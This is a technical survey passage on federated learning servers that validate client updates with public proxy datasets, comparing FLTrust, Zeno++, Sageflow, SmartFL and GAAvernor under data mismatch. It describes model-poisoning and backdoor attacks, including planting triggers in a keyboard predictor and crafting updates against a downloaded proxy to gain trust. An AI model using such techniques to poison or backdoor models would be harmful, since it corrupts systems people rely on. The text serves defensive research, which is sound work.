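# Public proxy datasets as validation data for federated learning servers

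## Why a federated server wants data of its own and what a public proxy is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners, known as clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server then merges the clients' changes into one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and proposed it for data such as typed messages and personal photographs, which are often too sensitive to copy into a data centre.

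The server never sees the training data, so it has little evidence for judging whether an incoming change came from honest training or from someone trying to spoil the model. Many defenses therefore give the server some clean data of its own. Where clean data from the task is hard to get, the server can use a public proxy dataset, which is openly available data that did not come from the clients and that stands in for the task data. For example, a server overseeing a model that reads handwritten digits might check it on digits scanned from envelopes.

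### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers wₜ. Each chosen client k makes a few training passes over its nₖ local examples and ends up with a slightly different list. The difference between its list and wₜ is the client update, Δₖ, and the client uploads it. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

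wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here n is the total number of examples across all participating clients. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their updates get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and most later work starts from it.

McMahan and colleagues expected data to differ between clients, since the data on one person's phone does not represent the data of all users. Clients whose local data do not follow one common distribution are usually called non-IID. FedAvg works reasonably well with such clients when all of them are honest, but most of the defenses below work less well with them.

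### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client is a participant that sends updates meant to damage the shared model or to plant hidden behaviour in it. Many papers call such a client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a malicious client controls its training data, its training procedure and settings, and the final numbers it uploads, and it can change all of these from one round to the next. It does not control the server's averaging or the training on honest devices.

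A single malicious client is enough to defeat FedAvg. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one such client can force any weighted average to equal any vector it likes. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the nine honest updates add up to S. If the tenth client wants the average to be U, it uploads 10U − S, and the average is (S + 10U − S)/10 = U. This attacker has to know what the others sent, but a client can carry out a cruder attack without knowing this by multiplying its own update by a large factor.

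An untargeted attack aims to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when some trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird and a phone keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. In their experiments, one malicious client selected in one round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task, compromising 8 of 80,000 participants was enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates such sudden model replacement as less realistic in deployed systems than a slower attack in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

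An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on almost any relevant validation set, while a backdoor may not lower it at all. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a digit classifier trained with FedAvg, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, was 100%. The error on ordinary digits was 2%, lower than the 4% without an attack.

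### Why comparing updates with one another falls short

The obvious repair is to replace the average with something less easily dragged about. The coordinate-wise median takes, for each of the model's numbers separately, the middle value among the clients. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages what remains. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates. If at most f of n clients are malicious, it gives client i the score

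sᵢ = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

and adopts the single update with the lowest score. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, lists these rules among the popular defenses against untargeted attacks. None of them needs any data on the server. What they need is for honest updates to be in the majority and to lie close together.

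*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures an aggregation rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average, divided by the honest updates' own mean squared distance from that average. It states that, with f malicious clients out of n, this ratio can stay finite only if honest clients are the majority (n > 2f), and that it is then at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule whose only input is the updates. With 100 clients, the minimum is 0.33 when 20 are malicious, 2 when 40 are and 24.5 when 49 are. When 50 are malicious, no guarantee of this kind is possible, because the server can't tell from the updates which half is honest.

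The floor is also a multiple of the honest clients' spread, so the more those clients differ, the more room an attacker has. Large differences can break these rules even with no attacker present. Suppose six of eleven clients hold the value −1 and five hold +1. The average is about −0.09, but the median is −1, which ignores five honest clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports the same effect in training. The experiment took MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, thinned it so that each successive digit was rarer than the last, and spread it unevenly over 20 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 98.75% test accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. Krum and the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. When every client had the same mix of data, both came within about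 a point of averaging. *SpectralKrum* (2025) also notes that Krum's guarantees assume tightly clustered honest updates, an assumption that non-IID data break.

An attacker can exploit the spread without sending anything abnormal. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client, so that its data count several times over. No filter can pick out the copies, because each is an honest update. With 5 of 25 clients mimicking, accuracy on non-IID digits fell to 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum, but was 92.73% with plain averaging.

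Attackers who know the server's rule can also optimise against it, and *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) developed such attacks for several rules. Cao and colleagues ran these tailored attacks on non-IID digits, again with 20 of 100 clients malicious. The error rate rose from 6% to 23% for the trimmed mean, 6% to 43% for the median and 10% to 91% for Krum. The attackers had complete knowledge of the system, which favoured the attack. But Cao and colleagues also gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which no real server would know.

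Comparing updates can still be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues repaired the old rules by sorting updates at random into small buckets, averaging within each bucket and applying the rule to the averages, which resemble one another far more than single updates do. However, one malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. With buckets of size s, the malicious share can grow by a factor of s, so fewer malicious clients are needed to reach the majority limit. This is probably a good trade-off when attackers are a small minority, and it requires no data, but it doesn't help a server that may face a malicious majority.

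### What a reference on the server adds

With clean data of its own, the server can check clients without relying on what they report. For example, the server can run each client's model on a hundred labelled digits and count the mistakes, or train on those digits itself and see whether a client's update points in the same direction as its own. Both methods judge each client separately, so the number of attackers no longer determines whether the defence works. *RSA* (2018), a paper on training with dissimilar clients, notes that scoring schemes with extra data on the server can work even when only one client is honest, but that such data may not always be available.

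The best-known demonstration is FLTrust, a method by Cao and colleagues that weights client updates by their agreement with an update computed on a small, clean "root dataset" of 100 examples. Under the attack that raised the median's error to 43%, FLTrust's error stayed at 6%, and on the same digits it tolerated up to 90% malicious clients. A model trained on the 100 root examples alone misclassified 21% of the test digits. Data too limited to train a good model can therefore still be good enough to check the clients' training, and the whole case for proxies depends on this difference. However, FLTrust's formal guarantee assumes that the server's data comes from the same distribution as the clients' combined data, which by definition is not assured for a proxy.

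A server with reference data must still decide how to use it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* also tried rejecting client models according to their error rate or loss on validation data, and concluded that new defenses were still needed. Non-IID clients are still hard to judge, because an honest client whose data are almost all sevens will send an update that looks odd beside one computed on all ten digits. Every method so far, with or without server data, also requires the server to inspect updates one by one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, prevents this.

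Possible sources of the server's data include samples that staff produce or label (Google has had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce such data), contributions from consenting users, artificially generated examples, and public datasets. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) objects that a validation set on the server compromises the privacy principle of federated learning. This objection has force against a set of clients' data but very little against data that were already public. Public data may already have been poisoned, though, a concern that Cao and colleagues raise about root data collected from the Internet.

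The larger difficulty is that federated learning exists for cases where public data are a poor match. McMahan and colleagues justified the method partly by arguing that chat messages read quite unlike Wikipedia, and that the photos on people's phones are probably quite different from typical Flickr photos. A proxy will therefore usually differ from the clients' data, and it is useful to know in what ways.

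### Three gaps between a proxy and the clients' data

Suppose the clients are training a model on handwritten digits like those in MNIST, and the server wants data to check it with. USPS contains digits from handwritten postal addresses, SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small general photographs of animals, objects and scenes. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) used all of these datasets in experiments on server-side checking in *Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*.

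A labelled dataset's distribution over inputs x and labels y factors as p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y). A proxy can be wrong in either factor or in the set of values y can take.

- A **class-mix gap** is a difference in p(y), in how often each class occurs. If the clients see all ten digits equally often and 40 of the server's 100 postal digits are ones, the images may be perfectly good and the mix is still off.
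- A **domain gap** is a difference in p(x | y): the classes are the same but the inputs come from another source, style, type of equipment or register of language. A seven on a brass door plate is still a seven, but it shares few pixels with one in ballpoint. The gap is modest for USPS and wide for SVHN.
- A **label-space gap** is a difference in the set of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has no class "seven", so its labels cannot say whether a digit model is right.

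The gaps often occur together. SVHN has a class-mix gap as well as a domain gap, because low digits are more common than high ones in house numbers. A gap can also occur largely on its own. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), clients learned to classify handwritten letters and the public data were MNIST digits, so the inputs were similar but the two datasets shared no classes. All three gaps are measured against the clients' combined data. Clients can also differ from one another, and public data that match the combined data do not remove those differences.

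### What a server does with a proxy

How much a gap between the proxy and the task's data matters depends on what the server uses the proxy for. To score client updates, as in FLTrust, the server computes a loss or a reference update. This requires correct labels in the task's own classes, so a proxy with a different label space can't be used for scoring.

Testing a model's behaviour places fewer demands on the proxy data. The server runs each client's model on the proxy and looks for outputs that suggest damage or a backdoor. Huang and colleagues use unlabelled images and check how confident the predictions are. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those the model is trained to handle, to look for backdoors. The labels on these inputs can be arbitrary because the server only checks whether a response it trained into the model survives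 the client's training. *Coward* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, attributes this choice of data to the privacy constraint, which left the server with no client data to use.

Distillation replaces or supplements parameter averaging by training one model to reproduce the outputs of others on a common set of inputs. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) presents FedDF, which does this on the server with unlabelled data. In FedMD, the clients first train on a labelled public set and then exchange their class scores on it. Lin and colleagues observe that each client's classifier must therefore cover the public classes as well as the private ones.

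| Use | What the proxy must supply | Candidates in the digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring updates (Cao and colleagues) | Inputs with correct labels in the task's classes | USPS, SVHN |
| Testing behaviour (Huang and colleagues; Li and Dai) | Inputs only, or inputs with arbitrary labels | USPS, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet |
| Distillation in FedDF (Lin and colleagues) | Inputs only | USPS, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet |
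| Distillation in FedMD (Li and Wang) | Labelled inputs, in classes that may differ from the task's | USPS, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet |

The candidate datasets meet the formal requirement, but they may not work well. For digits the requirement is easy to meet, because several labelled collections are free to download. Huang and colleagues point to medicine and fraud detection as fields where suitable samples are hard to collect and expensive to label by hand. In such fields, how the server uses a proxy may depend mainly on whether it can obtain labels at all.

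## Scoring client updates with a labelled proxy

When the server's data have correct labels in the task's own classes, the server can score each client update and weight it by its score. Of the four published methods that do this, FLTrust and Zeno++ compare a client's update with a gradient that the server computes on its own data. A gradient lists how the loss, a measure of the model's mistakes, changes with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Sageflow and SmartFL use the loss of the clients' models on the server's data. A poorly matched proxy can produce a gradient with the wrong direction or size, or rank models by loss in the wrong order. The four methods differ in which of these errors affect them.

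### FLTrust: agreement with a reference update

In each round the server trains the current shared model on its root dataset, just as a client trains on local data. This produces a server update, g₀. The server then handles each client update gᵢ in four steps:

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between the two updates, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
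2. It replaces negative cosines with zero. The result is the trust score, TSᵢ = ReLU(cᵢ) = max(cᵢ, 0).
3. It rescales the client update to the length of the server update: ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: g = Σ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σ TSᵢ. The shared model then moves by αg, where α is a learning rate.

The server uses its own update only as a reference for client updates and leaves it out of the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a trust score of 1, an attack optimised against FLTrust raised the error on non-IID digits to 94%, compared with 6% under the standard rule. When they removed the cut at zero, the error was 28% even when nobody attacked. Malicious clients who multiplied their updates by 100 drove the error to 94% if the server skipped the rescaling.

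FLTrust uses the direction of g₀, the server's update on the proxy data, to determine which clients count, and its length to determine how far the model moves. If unfamiliar proxy images make g₀ three times too long, every accepted client update also becomes three times too long. If the model already fits the proxy almost perfectly, g₀ shrinks towards zero and training stalls, even if the honest clients' data could still improve the model.

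### When the reference points the wrong way

Suppose each update is a vector of two numbers with length 1, so the rescaling changes nothing. Two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker sends (−0.6, 0.8). The goal is to recover the honest average, (0.9, −0.3).

With a good reference, g₀ = (1, 0), the cosines are 1, 0.8 and −0.6, so the trust scores are 1, 0.8 and 0. The aggregate is

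[1 · (1, 0) + 0.8 · (0.8, −0.6)] / 1.8 ≈ (0.91, −0.27)

which is very close to the honest average. Now suppose that a gap between the proxy and the clients' data turns the reference to g₀ = (0.6, 0.8). The trust scores become 0.6, 0 and 0.28, and the aggregate is

[0.6 · (1, 0) + 0.28 · (−0.6, 0.8)] / 0.88 ≈ (0.49, 0.25)

The second honest client no longer has any influence, the attacker has 32% of the total weight, and the second coordinate has the wrong sign. Plain averaging of all three updates would have given (0.40, 0.07), which is slightly nearer to the honest average, at a distance of 0.62 instead of 0.69. So a bad enough reference can be worse than no defense, at least against an attacker who doesn't inflate the update.

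Smaller errors in the reference do much less harm. The shifted reference is 53 degrees away from the good one. With a shift of less than 37 degrees, the attacker's score would have stayed at zero and only the balance between the two honest clients would have changed. Beyond 37 degrees the attacker gets a positive score, and at 53 degrees the second honest client's score falls to zero. We might therefore expect FLTrust to tolerate a moderate mismatch and then fail quite suddenly.

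Another weakness of a public proxy, compared with a privately collected root dataset, is that the attacker can download it. An attacker who works out that g₀ = (0.6, 0.8) can send (0, 1), which scores 0.8, more than either honest client. The aggregate is then about (0.43, 0.57).

### Zeno++: a pass mark for each update

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, address asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. The server has no batch of other updates to compare it with, and a malicious client may send many in a row. Each update must therefore pass a test on its own. The underlying score is the estimated fall in the server's loss minus a penalty for size:

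score(g) = f(x) − f(x − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient that a client sends, x is the current model, f is the loss on a random batch of the server's data, γ is the learning rate and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. An update that would lower the server's loss a lot gets a high score. A very small update can never get a very low score, which is reasonable because it can't do much damage.

Evaluating the loss afresh for every arriving update is expensive. Zeno++ therefore replaces the fall in loss with its first-order approximation:

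score(g) ≈ γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖²

where v is the gradient of the server's loss. The server recomputes v in the background, so it may come from a slightly older version of the model. Before scoring, the server rescales g to the length of v. It accepts the update if the score is at least −γε, where ε is a tolerance, and otherwise discards it.

After the rescaling every update has the same length, so the size penalty is the same for all of them. The test then simplifies to

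cos(g, v) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Zeno++ applies a threshold to the same angle that FLTrust turns into a weight, and it also depends on the proxy's gradient for both direction and size. With a threshold of 0.1 in the example above, a server using the good reference accepts both honest clients and rejects the attacker. If it uses the shifted reference, it accepts the first honest client and the attacker but rejects the second honest client. The attacker's update then counts in full, whereas FLTrust would have given it less than half the weight of the first honest client's update.

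Raising the pass mark to 0.3 would exclude this attacker, but also more of the honest clients with unusual data. Xie and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the settings ρ and ε. A larger ρ can speed up convergence but lets fewer updates through, and a larger ε lets more updates through, including malicious ones.

Of the four methods, Zeno++ comes closest to being designed for a proxy. The Zeno++ paper suggests that a trusted third party could supply the validation data, or that trusted participants could upload some of their own data with noise added. It describes this data as likely to be small and different from the training data, and therefore useful for checking gradients but not for training.

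### Sageflow and SmartFL: loss on the server's data

*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues) combines an entropy filter with loss-weighted averaging, in a system that also handles slow devices. Entropy measures how undecided a model's predictions are. If a model gives class y the probability p(y), the entropy is −Σ p(y) log p(y). For ten classes, it is 2.30 when all are equally likely, and about 0.55 when one class gets 90% and the other nine share the rest equally. The server runs the client models on its data and filters out those whose predictions are too undecided, as those of a damaged model often are. This step needs no labels. The server then uses labels to compute the loss of each remaining model, and gives more weight to models with lower loss.

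A domain gap is a problem for the filter because an honest client's model, trained only on pen strokes, may make uncertain predictions on house numbers and look damaged. A difference in class mix can reverse the order of the models' losses. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.2 on ones and 0.8 on other digits, while model B has 0.6 on ones and 0.4 on the others. If 10% of the server's digits are ones, A's loss is 0.74 and B's is 0.42, so B gets more weight. If 70% are ones, A's loss is 0.38 and B's is 0.54, so A gets more weight. The losses are equal at 50%. A proxy that is equally hard for every model preserves the order, even if all the losses are high.

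SmartFL replaces fixed scoring formulas with a search. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Federated Learning against both Data Heterogeneity and Poisoning Attack*, have the server choose the aggregation weights that work best on its own labelled data. If wᵢ is the model that client i returns, the server solves

minimise Lₛ(Σ pᵢ wᵢ), subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

where Lₛ is the loss on the server's data. It measures the loss of the combined model, adjusts the weights pᵢ to reduce that loss, restores the two constraints and repeats. A harmful model should end up with a weight near zero.

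In SmartFL, the server learns only one weight per client, which is far easier than adjusting the whole model on the same images. In experiments with 80 clients, of whom 40% took part in each round, it learned 32 weights from 128 labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with extremely uneven data across clients and no attackers, FedAvg reached 34% accuracy, fine-tuning the entire averaged model on the server's images reached 45%, and SmartFL reached 53%. The fine-tuned model clearly overfitted, as it eventually classified the server's own images perfectly.

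SmartFL can only mix the models it receives, but the best mix for the proxy need not be the best for the clients. To apply the loss-based methods to the same two-dimensional example, let the shared model be at the origin and the proxy loss be half the squared distance from g₀. The models from the first honest client, the second honest client and the attacker then have losses of 0, 0.2 and 1.6 under the good reference and 0.4, 1.0 and 0.72 under the shifted one. Under the shifted reference, the attacker has a lower loss than the second honest client, and SmartFL would give the attacker 40% of the weight. The table lists values in the same client order.

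| Method | What it needs the proxy to get right | Good reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Gradient direction and size | Weights 0.56, 0.44, 0 | Weights 0.68, 0, 0.32 |
| Zeno++, pass mark 0.1 | Gradient direction and size | Accept, accept, reject | Accept, reject, accept |
| Sageflow | Loss ranking, and entropy for the filter | Losses 0, 0.2, 1.6 | Losses 0.4, 1.0, 0.72 |
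| SmartFL | Loss ranking of mixed models | Weights 1, 0, 0 | Weights 0.6, 0, 0.4 |

Even with the good reference, SmartFL drops an honest client here because the first client's model alone fits the proxy perfectly. This does little harm in one round, but SmartFL could drop a client in every round if the proxy represents that client's data poorly.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues also compared three of these methods under attack, with server data taken from the same collection as the clients' data. FLTrust was the strongest competitor to SmartFL and resisted attacks in almost all settings, but its training was unstable and sometimes failed, which they attribute to noise in the server's gradient. Sageflow failed when clients' data were very uneven and attackers sent reversed gradients, because honest and malicious models no longer differed clearly in entropy. A simpler rule that weighted clients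 by their accuracy on the server's data worked fairly well against clients who trained on false labels but not against clients who tampered directly with their models. SmartFL was stable with up to 70% malicious clients. It also gave malicious clients small weights from the first rounds, whereas the other methods did so only once the model was well trained. SmartFL's designers made this comparison, but the other methods' failures are informative because they occurred without any proxy gap.

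The same researchers tested SmartFL with a skewed class mix in the server's data. As the ratio between the largest and smallest class grew, SmartFL kept a clear lead over FedAvg, while fine-tuning lost most of its lead. The result shows that a biased sample can help to combine models from honest clients. It doesn't show that such a sample can expose malicious clients, because the test included none.

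### What the proofs require of the server's data

The appendix to FLTrust contains a lemma that limits how far the aggregate g can be from ∇F, the gradient of the expected loss on the clients' data:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖

(In the proof, g and g₀ are gradients instead of updates. For a single training step the two differ only in sign.) The lemma holds for any number of malicious clients, and the server's error enters it multiplied by three. The proof is short:

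- The distance from g to ∇F is at most the distance from g to g₀ plus the distance from g₀ to ∇F.
- After rescaling, every client's gradient has length ‖g₀‖, so their weighted average g is no longer than that. The distance from g to g₀ is therefore at most 2‖g₀‖.
- The length ‖g₀‖ is at most ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + ‖∇F‖. Substituting this gives the three errors and the two gradients.

Any gap between the proxy and the clients' data makes ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ larger. In the two-dimensional example, with the honest average standing in for ∇F, shifting the reference raises the server's error from 0.32 to 1.14, the bound from 2.85 to 5.32, and the aggregate's actual error from 0.04 to 0.69. The bound is very loose in both cases.

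The factor of three is unnecessary. Since g is no longer than g₀, we have ‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ ‖g₀‖ + ‖∇F‖ ≤ ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖, so the server's error has a coefficient of one. This shorter argument uses the rescaling but not the trust scores. The lemma therefore guards against oversized updates but not against updates in the wrong direction. Even if g₀ equals ∇F exactly, the bound allows an aggregate that points the opposite way, although FLTrust's cut at zero would prevent this.

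The convergence theorem built on this lemma also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks. It requires both the root data and every client's own data to follow the clients' combined distribution, which excludes non-IID clients. Under these assumptions the server's only error is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of root examples. A proxy gap adds an error that remains however many examples the server collects.

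The theorem has a more basic problem. For the model to approach the optimum, it requires that

√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL < 1

where μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, and Δ₂ is a sampling-error term that can't be negative. The proof sets the learning rate α to μ/(2L²), which makes the last term μ/L. The left side then exceeds 1 for every possible μ and L. For example, if μ is a tenth of L, the first and last terms alone add up to about 1.10. The theorem consequently does not establish convergence even with matched data, and the case for FLTrust rests on its experiments.

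The Zeno++ analysis makes a weaker assumption, which a proxy could satisfy. It requires the expected squared difference between the server's gradient and the true gradient to stay below some value V₃. Because V₃ appears in the error that remains after training, a worse proxy weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. SmartFL's convergence proof similarly assumes that the server's loss and the clients' loss differ only slightly for every mixture of client models. A separate bound for SmartFL has one term that shrinks as the server collects more examples and another, for the discrepancy between the server's and clients' data distributions, that does not. The server would need the clients' data to measure any of these differences.

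### Root data with the wrong class mix

How large a mismatch FLTrust can withstand therefore has to be tested experimentally. Cao and colleagues tested mismatched class proportions on six datasets, with 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients. They took an increasing share of the root examples from one class and split the rest evenly among the others. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 means the class proportions match. At 0.4, one class has 40 examples and the others have six or seven each. At 0.8, the others have two or three each, and at 1.0 they have none.

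In a single training step, the server's gradient is an average of the class gradients, weighted by how common each class is in its data. If ten classes are equally common among the clients but the favoured class has a share b of the server's data, the error in the reference is at most 2(b − 0.1) times the length of the longest class gradient. This limit is 0.6 times that length when b is 0.4 and 1.4 times when b is 0.8. A server that knew the clients' class mix could correct the error by reweighting its examples, as long as it had some from every class.

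The table shows error rates. The Trim attack is tailored to the trimmed mean and the median, and the adaptive attack is optimised against FLTrust.

| Dataset | No attack, share 0.8 | Trim, matched | Trim, 0.4 | Trim, 0.6 | Trim, 0.8 | Adaptive, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, IID clients | 5% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 46% | 12% |
| MNIST digits, non-IID clients | 11% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
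| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% | 14% | 15% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 90% | 20% | 24% | 63% | 90% | 68% |
| HAR (phone motion sensors) | 7% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 13% | 13% | 14% | 20% | 20% | 89% |

Error rises most steeply on CIFAR-10. Under the Trim attack, it is 20% with matched data, 24% at a share of 0.4 and 63% at 0.6. At 0.8 it is 90% even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten equally common classes. At the same share, error under the Trim attack is only 14% on the motion-sensor dataset and 20% on the tissue dataset. The type of model does not explain the difference, since the CIFAR-10 and tissue experiments used the same network architecture.

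The tolerance also depends on the attack. At a share of 0.6, the tissue classifier withstood the Trim attack but collapsed under the adaptive attack. The digit classifier with IID clients had an error of 12% under both attacks but 89% under the attack tailored to Krum. Results for one attack are therefore a poor guide to how much mismatch is safe. The adaptive attack seems most relevant for a public proxy because it assumes the attacker knows the server's update.

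By contrast, the backdoor attack success rate never exceeded 6% on any dataset up to a share of 0.8, perhaps because the attack in these tests relied on inflated updates, which the rescaling cancels. But a low success rate does not guarantee a usable model, since on CIFAR-10 at a share of 0.8 the rate was zero and the model was useless.

The results are encouraging when class imbalance is moderate. With 40 of the 100 root examples in one class, error rose by at most seven percentage points over the matched case across all attacks and all six datasets. Few public digit collections are that imbalanced, so a difference in class mix alone is probably not the main obstacle for digits.

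These results do not transfer directly to public proxies. Cao and colleagues drew every root dataset from the clients' own clean data and then removed those examples from the clients. The images therefore had the same source and style, and only the class mix changed. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey with its own benchmark, used data from outside the clients, running FLTrust and Sageflow with SVHN house numbers as the proxy.

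In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) repeated the class-mix experiment on Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, and found a gentler decline. As before, 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Share of one class in the root data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.7 | 61.9% | 47.1% |
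| 0.9 | 60.2% | 43.1% |

Between the first and last rows, accuracy under attack falls from about 65% to 43%. Almost 14 of those 22 points are also lost when all clients are honest, so a mismatched root dataset lowers accuracy even without an attacker. The first row is mismatched too, because its class share of 0.1 is ten times what an even split across 100 classes would give. The full loss from the mismatch may therefore be larger than the table shows. Mouri and colleagues still recommend FLTrust where a small trusted dataset is available, but warn that it is very sensitive to the class mix.

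### One root dataset for many kinds of client

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) argues that when clients differ widely, a single root dataset may not represent all of them, so FLTrust may give honest clients low trust scores. Its example is a phone keyboard whose users in Wisconsin write much like one another but differently from users in Alabama.

They propose sorting clients into groups with similar data and giving each group its own root dataset. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within each group, and a central server averages the results. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients in ten groups, accuracy under the Trim attack was 51.65%, compared with 32.57% for ordinary FLTrust. Under the attack tailored to Krum, it was 48.37% compared with 32.13%. Without an attack, the two methods were almost equal, at 53.96% and 53.34%, so the benefit came mainly from better resistance to these attacks.

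These results are weaker evidence than they appear, for two reasons. First, Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 results of Cao and colleagues, who reported about 80% accuracy for FLTrust under the same attack, so the gain is measured against an unusually weak baseline. Second, the grouped method used ten times as much server data as ordinary FLTrust, because each of its ten groups had 100 root examples. When the researchers instead divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.27% to 78.82%, well below ordinary FLTrust's 95.22%. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of more representative data from that of more data.

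Grouping did not help against every attack. When malicious clients trained on false labels, ordinary FLTrust did better on CIFAR-10, with 52.81% against 50.01% for the grouped version. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that with only ten clients in a group, a few wrongly trusted ones have more influence.

Another experiment used wildlife photographs from three African sites, with one group of clients per site. Under the Trim attack, accuracy fell from 63.83% to 42.97% with FLTrust but only from 64.55% to 60.29% with the grouped version. Yet plain FedAvg, which has no defense, had the best accuracy in all three settings, including under attack. Training lasted only 200 rounds, and the photographs varied greatly in light, weather and camera position even within one site. In such conditions, low trust scores may harm honest clients more than the attackers could have.

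## Proxies drawn from a different source than the clients' data

Cao and colleagues took FLTrust's root data from the same collection as the clients' data. Only a few studies have given the server labelled data from a different source. They used restaurant reviews and medical records from another state, digits from three other collections, photographs from another image library and, in one case, Japanese characters. The outcomes range from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure, and how different the proxy appears from the clients' data is a poor predictor of the outcome.

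### Reviews and medical records from another state

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Justinian’s GAAvernor*, proposed a defense for servers that may face a malicious majority. GAAvernor is an agent, a small neural network that learns by trial and error to decide how much weight each client deserves. Each round t has four steps:

1. The agent receives the clients' gradients Vᵢ, the current model θₜ and the model's loss on the server's data.
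2. It outputs a weight αᵢ for each client. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
3. The server moves the model to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − λ Σ αᵢVᵢ, where λ is the learning rate.
4. The agent receives a reward equal to the fall in loss on the server's data, f(θₜ) − f(θₜ₊₁).

SmartFL also looks for weights that lower the server's loss. GAAvernor differs in that its agent draws on how clients behaved in earlier rounds.

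Pan and colleagues call the server's data a "quasi-validation set". It consists of fewer than ten labelled examples from a domain similar to the clients'. The formal requirement is that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the server's distribution P and the clients' distribution D must be finite:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / D(z)), summed over all possible examples z

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the server's source can produce an example that could never occur among the clients.

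This requirement is much harder to meet for some of the three kinds of gap than for others. Suppose the clients have ten equally common classes and the server's data cover only five of them, but otherwise match. Every server example is then twice as likely under P as under D, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. A domain gap can make the divergence much larger. If no client would ever hold a photograph of a house number, the divergence between SVHN and the clients' handwriting is infinite, even if the photographs are easy to read. Applied strictly, the assumption rules out many public datasets that a server might want to use.

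For a convex and smooth loss, and a fixed share β of malicious clients among n, Pan and colleagues prove that after t steps the model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by less than

2RM / √((1 − β)nt) + SηR² / t + √2 · ‖f‖∞ · √KL(P‖D)

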